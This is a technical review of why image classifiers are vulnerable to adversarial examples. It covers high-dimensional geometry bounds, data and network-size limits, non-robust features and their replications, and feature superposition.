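Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere it is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer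 than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian number exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere, but it assumes nothing about the model. Three networks of very different designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, came close to the limit. Their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

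The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one that makes none. Its hidden units square their inputs, so it in effect rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When the supply of training points was unlimited, all the weights ended up in this range. With a million training points, 325 fell outside it, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. The effects of weights that were too large and too small cancelled out at almost every point, but an attacker could search for a point where they did not.

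*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to solve the task robustly, which is to link any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. This links nearly all pairs on the inner sphere and almost none on the outer sphere, so the pattern of links shows which sphere a point is on, even after a small perturbation.

The spheres experiment undermines the claim that adversarial examples reveal nothing about representation. The two classes differ in their distance from the centre. The network with 325 wrong weights computed a different quantity that almost always gave the same answer. Adversarial examples revealed the difference after 20 million random tests had failed to. Geometry explains why the errors lay so close to ordinary points, but it does not explain why the network had learned the wrong quantity.

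### From spheres to photographs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for the cube that contains every possible image with n numbers between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class at any point, where an even spread over the cube has a density of 1. Suppose that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then, with probability at least

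1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from the class is either mislabelled already or within an L2 distance of ε from an image with a different label. The exponent here follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is 99.3%. In 150,528 dimensions, an L2 norm of 1 allows a change of 0.0026 to every number, less than one step in an 8-bit image.

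The theorem holds even for a classifier that labels every point in the cube correctly. A nearby image with a different label would then really belong to another class, so the theorem would show only that the classes lie close together.

Photographs also violate the assumption that makes the bound strong. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the photographs of one class fill a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class fills by fitting a box around it, using three collections of pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average box had about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume, so U is at least e⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. For perturbations of the size that attacks typically use, the formula then gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. The estimate is rough because the researchers had to add many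 flipped, cropped and filtered copies to each class to make it. Still, the exponent would have to fall from 80,000 to about 11 before the formula gave a probability above zero.

People classify photographs well despite small perturbations, which suggests that the errors are avoidable. Starting from this observation, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small volume. If the regions that hold the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist. Nobody has shown that real classes are well separated, and regions of small volume can still lie close together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness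 is impossible".

Higher resolution seems to make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to several sizes and trained separate networks on each. As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. The typical change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of two to five. They leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

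Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to image size. By that measure, networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks did not. For these digits, at least, the extra weakness therefore came from ordinary training.

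A network's error rate on ordinary images does not determine how close its errors are to those images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images but much harder to attack. A defender of the geometric account can reply that the errors in noise are the ones that matter, since adversarial training reduces those too. Even so, a given accuracy on photographs does not make errors this close unavoidable.

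### How large a network's classes are

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the geometry of the network's classes rather than in that of the data. They generate many images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a network assigns a chosen label with 90% confidence, then estimate in how many directions the images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, whereas photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20. Any image would then be close to the region of images that the network confidently gives each label. For CLIP, the region for a string of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

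Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, although even the most robust network's regions varied in about 250 directions. Most of the collected images looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks, in the classes with the smallest regions, were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation supports the theory less than it appears to, because the measured dimension partly reflects how easily the network is fooled, which is what the dimension is meant to explain. Each search starts from random noise and stops once the network's confidence passes 90%. If the network is easily fooled, the search stops early and the image stays close to the noise, which varies in every direction and so raises the measured dimension. The noise-like images still show that the network's "dog" region contains a great deal besides dogs.

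### Too little data or too small a network

If a robust classifier is possible, training must be failing to find it, possibly because there is too little data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses two classes that form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres in d dimensions. Each coordinate of a centre is about 1 in size, and the noise can be much larger, of the order of d^(1/4). A single labelled example, used as the weights of a linear classifier, is enough for 99% accuracy. Those weights are mostly noise, whose effects cancel out on ordinary test points but add up under attack.

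Averaging √d examples reduces the noise in each weight to about the size of the signal. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning method can become robust to a fixed L-infinity budget with fewer examples. They also found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Later gains from hundreds of millions of synthetic images fit this account. But more data may not be enough. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the performance gap between robust and standard models.

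Another possibility is that the networks are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most an output can change per unit change in the input. They considered models that fit n training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, as a network does when it memorises mislabelled images. For such a model with p parameters and d-dimensional inputs, L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p).

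The proof uses concentration of measure, which means that a smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that a given smooth function fits n noisy labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L². A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, although n are enough if the fit need not be smooth.

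Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this reasoning highly speculative, partly because it requires guessing how many dimensions photographs effectively have. The law also gives only a minimum size, so a network that meets it can still be fragile.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives related limits without assuming concentration, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the original bound for data that concentrate less strongly, under an extra condition on the family of models.

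### Solutions that training prefers

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some kinds rather than others is called implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with two layers of weights, trained on inputs nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network can fit the data robustly by giving each training example its own hidden unit. Changing a predicted label then takes a perturbation of order √d, comparable to the distance between examples.

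If gradient descent with very small steps fits all the labels, it approaches a different solution, which a much smaller perturbation can defeat. Training favours small weights that still separate the examples by a fixed score, which is different from keeping the boundary far from the inputs. The perturbation is a scaled sum of all the training inputs, with a plus sign for one class and a minus for the other. Adding or subtracting it, depending on the class, flips the label of every training example. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on every two-layer network that this training could produce. The theorem thus reproduces both transfer and universal perturbations. It requires fewer examples than dimensions, but in experiments the same perturbation flipped almost all labels in larger datasets.

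Networks can also be fragile before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various image networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof does not apply to trained networks, because their weights are not random, but training may not remove the weakness.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how the boundary might move during training. In this model, natural images lie on a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, within the space of all images. The boundary first moves quickly until it almost coincides with the sheet, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A tiny step off the sheet is enough to cross the boundary, and because the step leads away from all natural images,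 the perturbation looks like noise instead of the new class. This account resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the errors on the concentric spheres lay on the data surface.

### What the accounts imply about representation

If geometry alone were responsible, an adversarial example would show only that a network is imperfect, which its ordinary test errors already show. If the cause were a shortage of data, the network would still have learned the right quantity, though noisily, and more examples would reduce the noise. If networks are too small to fit their training data smoothly, some of their steepest responses may come from memorised exceptions and need not reflect anything about pandas in general.

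Under the dimpled manifold model, a network's internal states could track ears and eyes in every real photograph and still produce nonsense on images just off the manifold of photographs, where training never tested them. Salvatore and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a good representation, because if static can produce a state as easily as a photograph of a dog can, that state is a poor indicator of dogs.

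Vardi and colleagues' theorem also shows that a network can be robust without representing the structure of its inputs. Their robust network memorises the training set one unit at a time, and it would do so equally well for random points, which contain no objects or parts. All these accounts treat an image as a point in space, so they don't explain which properties of the image a network uses to label it.

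## Features that predict the label but that people cannot see

Training rewards a network for using any property of an image that predicts the label, even one that people cannot see. For example, photographs of gibbons might share a faint pattern that photographs of pandas lack. A network would learn this pattern along with the fur and the faces, and an attacker could then make the network answer "gibbon" by adding the pattern to a picture of a panda, without visibly changing the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that many adversarial examples arise this way. If so, the network mislabels the panda because it detects a pattern that does predict "gibbon" in unaltered photographs.

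### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a single number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. For simplicity they take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is again the average over the data. The product is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label. A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

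E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can change the inputs so that the feature points to the wrong label on average. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the data, how large a change the attacker is allowed to make, and the norm used to measure that change.

### Ten thousand faint features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which fragile features together predict the label better than a visible one. In a concrete version, each input is a list of 10,001 numbers. The first is the visible feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 are faint features, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 if the label is +1, or −0.04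 if the label is −1.

A single faint number has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.04 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.997% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.08 can shift every faint number by 0.08 against the label. This moves their mean from 0.04 to −0.04, so their average gives the wrong label 99.997% of the time. The same shift reduces the visible number from 1 to 0.92, which does not change its sign. Under the definitions, the visible feature's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and the average's falls from 0.97 to −0.97.

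No classifier can do very well on both ordinary and attacked inputs here. The attack makes the faint numbers for one label look as they ordinarily do for the other, so they usually conflict with the visible number. Such conflicts occur in about 5% of ordinary inputs, and a very accurate classifier has to rely on the faint numbers when they do. Under attack they occur in about 95% of inputs, 19 times the ordinary share, and relying on the faint numbers gives the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of r on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19r under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

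More data would not remove this conflict, though it would fix the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. Adversarial training would lead a linear classifier to use only the visible number and score 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. A classifier trained only on features that correlated fairly well with the label was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated features made it more accurate but less robust.

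The example also suggests that training would give a network large effective weights in directions people do not notice, because each faint feature adds a little accuracy. An attacker can exploit all of these features at once.

### Training on images with wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people. They started with a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a new label, found a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made the network give that label, and stored the altered image with the new label. A picture that clearly showed a deer might now be labeled "dog". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

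In one version they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of an image did not predict its label. The fresh network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a harder version, each class took the label of the next class in the list, so every deer was labeled "dog" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would label new photographs of deer "dog" and get almost everything wrong. The fresh network gave the right label to 43.7% of test images and the next class's label to only 16.2%. It also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, networks trained on random labels scored 87.9% and those trained on shifted labels scored 64.4%.

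If the perturbations had only moved images into regions where the first network made mistakes, the second network would have learned patterns that didn't help it classify ordinary photographs. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting shifted-label set classified 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and put 65.5% in the class after the correct one, as expected if it had learned from the visible content.

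The account would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Removing the non-robust features

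If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they took another random image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the network's last layer before the scores. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Any property the robust network ignored came from the random starting image, so it should not predict the label.

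| How the CIFAR-10 network was made | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

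Changing only the training images gave the network a good deal of robustness, even though training included no adversarial examples. Images rebuilt with a standard network did not have this effect. Architecture and training method therefore can't be the only causes of the vulnerability, because they were ordinary in both cases. But the network trained on filtered images was still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, which suggests that either some non-robust features got through the filter or such features are only part of the cause.

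### Replications and distribution shift

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*), and no attempt at replication failed.

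Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the result as one case of a wider problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. An adversarial example is the worst shift that a small change to the input can produce. Superficial correlations can be very informative. Networks given only the finest detail of ImageNet photographs, which looks plain grey to people, still reach 50% accuracy. Adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial features with another. In one test it lowered accuracy on artificially foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

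In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to the comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that small perturbations are only a small part of what networks should withstand. They took the results on fine detail as further evidence that networks use features people can't make sense of.

### Information from the first network

The labels in the main experiment came from a trained network, so they could have carried information about that network into the new training set. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this can happen without any perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching about 63% accuracy. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. In another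 experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, assigning the label "8" to a dress, for example. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels scored 91% on digits.

Wallace called this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks of different designs had learned from the altered images, so the first network could have passed on only its features, not its weights. Those features would not have helped on ordinary photographs unless they predicted labels there. For example, a half-trained network may link green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network can learn the link from this mistake, and the link helps it label ordinary photographs because frogs often do appear against green.

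The reply seems right for the shifted labels, where the visible content pointed to the wrong class. Still, the clothing pictures contained no digits, so the information about digits must have come through the labels. Likewise, the altered deer may have taught the second network about dogs only because the first network classified them as dogs. The experiment shows that the first network used something that predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs, but not that each altered deer contains a dog pattern identifiable without that network.

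Visible features might leak into the training set too. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature doesn't predict them at first, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards each new label, and a network can learn from that small change. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested for this with a classifier limited to ten robust features. After training on the randomly labelled images, it scored 23.5% on ordinary ones, well above chance. With shifted labels it scored 6.8%, below chance, because the attack is too small to reverse the robust features, which still indicate the original class. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random ones.

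### Adversarial examples with no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. His attack searched for a change that would make one ResNet-18 give a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the correct label. With changes limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained ResNet-18 gave the chosen label only 0.8% of the time. Projected gradient descent fooled the target network about as often, but its examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

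Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. The table sets his results beside the original ones.

| Perturbations in the shifted-label training images | Test images given the right label | Test images given the next class's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
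| Nakkiran, standard attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When the perturbations did not transfer, the new network learned from the visible content and got almost every ordinary image wrong. The target network's errors came from its own quirks, not from anything general in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since the new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

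Engstrom and colleagues stressed that their network followed the non-robust features more often than the visible features when the two conflicted. The table shows that this depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version of the standard attack, the new network followed the visible features more often.

Nakkiran also devised a task that, by his account, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all white or all black, with pixel values near +1 or −1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the images are mislabelled. A simple classifier could withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Fitting the wrong labels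 required a steep function, much as Bubeck and Sellke's law would suggest, and that steepness made the network vulnerable to small changes.

### Ensembles and containments

The original definition covers too much, according to Nakkiran. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on inputs nearby. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixels. Under an L2 budget of ε, the robust usefulness of such a feature is

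usefulness − ε · ‖a‖/σ,

where a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over real images. A feature is fragile if its weights are large compared with how much it varies from one real image to the next.

Goh measured the main patterns of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly useful but fragile. He could construct such features in two ways:

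- An ensemble adds up many fragile patterns that are each nearly useless, as in the example with ten thousand faint numbers.
- A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The robust part predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse the total by changing the useless part.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifier relies on a containment, a feature that combines a robust part indicating the class with a number unrelated to the class. An attack changes only the number, so a deer altered in this way and labelled "dog" would still have the robust part that indicates a deer. A network trained on such images would therefore fail on ordinary photographs. The new network that Ilyas and colleagues trained did not fail, which suggests that the standard attack had changed something more like an ensemble. Tilting may still explain other adversarial examples, including those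 from which a network learns nothing useful. Goh noted that there was still no concise definition separating the two cases.

### Other ways of learning

A feature that captures something important about images should be useful for more than predicting labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three training methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal states for altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method, trained networks on each, and fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal states.

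They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images. Across the four methods, which included ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. Guessing would give slightly more than 0.1. The failure also occurred in the other direction. Non-robust features from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning, but only 19% under supervised training and 10% under masked image modelling.

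Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

These results do not refute the original claim, which was only that the features correlate with the label. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 is a very small part of a picture. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it preserve such a small pattern, and the linear classifier can't recover what the network has discarded, even if the pattern predicts labels in ordinary photographs. But the results are evidence against treating non-robust features as general knowledge about what is in a picture. A feature that responded to ears, for instance, should help a network fill in a hidden ear as well as label the animal.

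Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between training methods. Part of this gap came from the choice of attack. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas pushing the network's internal state away from its state on the original input lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

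### Separating features from quirks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how many adversarial examples use features of the data and how many use a network's own quirks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the original image with that on the altered one. They divided the difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class, and a result near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of one network.

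On CIFAR-10, many successful attacks with very small budgets used quirks, but most of those above a certain budget used features. Ordinary changes such as flipping, cropping, slight rotation and altered colours also affected the two kinds differently. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time after such changes, whereas 86% of examples designed not to transfer returned to the correct label. Adversarially trained networks resisted quirk-based attacks well, and shifting their features took a much larger budget, about 32/255.

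By the same measure, the supposedly robust images that Ilyas and colleagues' filter produces still contain non-robust features. This could explain why Crawford and colleagues found a robust accuracy of only 2.0% with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 after training on such images, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. However, the measure treats whatever the five networks share as a feature of the data, and networks with the same design and training could also share a quirk.

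Non-robust features may also cause mistakes on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds ordinary test images that adversarially trained networks handle better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images, and describes robust features there as more anatomically meaningful and non-robust ones as noise-like.

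### What the network tracks

The shifted-label experiment is hard to explain unless standard networks use patterns that predict the labels of new photographs and that a small perturbation can reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of classifiers to a Potemkin village therefore needs some qualification, because a network can lack the concept of a panda and still have learned a real regularity in pictures of pandas.

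The experiments do not show what these regularities are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a feature would be fragile, but it would still respond to part of the animal. Other features may respond to the background, or to patterns unconnected to any object in the scene. Features of all these kinds could pass the tests of Ilyas and colleagues, which measure only whether a feature predicts the label.

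A classifier that averages the ten thousand faint numbers predicts the label more reliably than one that uses the visible number, even if none of the faint numbers measures anything about an animal. When an attacker reverses the faint numbers, the classifier still detects them accurately, but its label is wrong because they no longer have their usual connection to the animal.

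## Interference between features that share the same neurons

A network can also make errors because its features interfere with one another. When a network stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, the features overlap, so changing some of them also changes the values the network computes for others. An attacker can exploit this interference to cause errors.

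### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a plane. Suppose this layer has to store five features, such as the presence of an ear, a wheel, a leaf, a window and a beak. It can give each feature a direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1, and space the five arrows 72 degrees apart. The state of the layer is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the state extends along that feature's arrow. For the first feature this gives

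readout = x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅,

where 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and −0.81 the cosine of 144 degrees. The last four terms are interference, or crosstalk.

If only the ear is present, with a value of 1, the readouts are 1 for the ear, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. A unit that computes max(0, readout − 0.31) then outputs 0.69 for the ear and zero for the four absent features, and longer arrows can make up for the reduction. The scheme fails for some combinations of features. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1, the readout for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62 even though feature 2 is absent. But if each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the other four are absent in 81% of the cases where a given feature is present.

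An attacker can produce a bad combination on purpose. Raising x₂ and x₅ by ε and lowering x₃ and x₄ by ε moves the readout of feature 1 by

(0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 + 0.809)ε ≈ 2.24ε,

although feature 1 has not changed. If the other four features start at zero and cannot go below it, the attacker can only raise them, which moves the readout up by 0.62ε or down by 1.62ε. With five neurons, each feature could have a dimension of its own, and the movement would be zero.

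Packing more features into the same number of dimensions makes the attack stronger. If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, any two feature directions overlap by about 0.2, and changing 99 of the features by ε each can move the readout of the remaining one by about 20ε. Ordinary inputs cause less interference because most features are absent and the contributions of the rest partly cancel.

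### What small networks learn

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrower layer and then rebuild it. When every feature was always present, a network kept only as many features as the narrow layer had dimensions. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and later in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Networks without the final max(0, ·) step never stored extra features, because they had no way to filter out the interference.

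Elhage and colleagues then attacked these networks with perturbations whose L2 norm was at most a tenth of an average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlimited data would not remove the weakness, because storing features with overlap is still the best solution for a network this narrow. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the norm of the attacks reached 80% of the input's. The researchers were hesitant to say how far these results explain adversarial examples in practice.

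### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025), Gorton and Lewis go further and argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They offer one theoretical line of evidence and three experimental ones. The theoretical one is a list of six known facts that superposition could explain. For example, perturbations would look like noise if an attack nudges many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

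In the first, they varied superposition in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They could not set it directly, so they trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature appeared in the training data, from 100% to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. When they built attacks using Elhage and colleagues' method, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

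Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, so this experiment did not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis expect that side effect to work against their result, because rarer features leave fewer active units for an attack to use. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally rare features. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they examined, average interference was about twice as high in those trained without it. Yet the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features overlap may matter as well as how many overlaps there are.

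The third experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier whose features nobody knows in advance. Gorton and Lewis could not control its superposition, so they varied only robustness, comparing versions trained adversarially on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activity when limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions.

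In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated an average of 126 of the autoencoders' dictionary features, while an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. The single-step attack raised the number only to 128.

Both measures have other possible explanations. The autoencoder's error may be lower for adversarially trained networks because they ignore much of the fine detail in an image, which could make their activity less varied and so easier to rebuild, however much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation except reduced superposition. An autoencoder may also need many directions to describe any unusual activity. The comparison with clean images can't rule this out, because it didn't include images distorted in some harmless way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in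 Neural Networks*, that untested confounds limit what the autoencoder results show about interference.

### Whether robust networks store fewer features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also fitted sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activity spread over the dictionary and got a different answer. Their effective number of features is e raised to the entropy of that spread. Activity shared equally among 50 directions counts as 50 features, and the number is lower if a few of those directions carry most of the activity.

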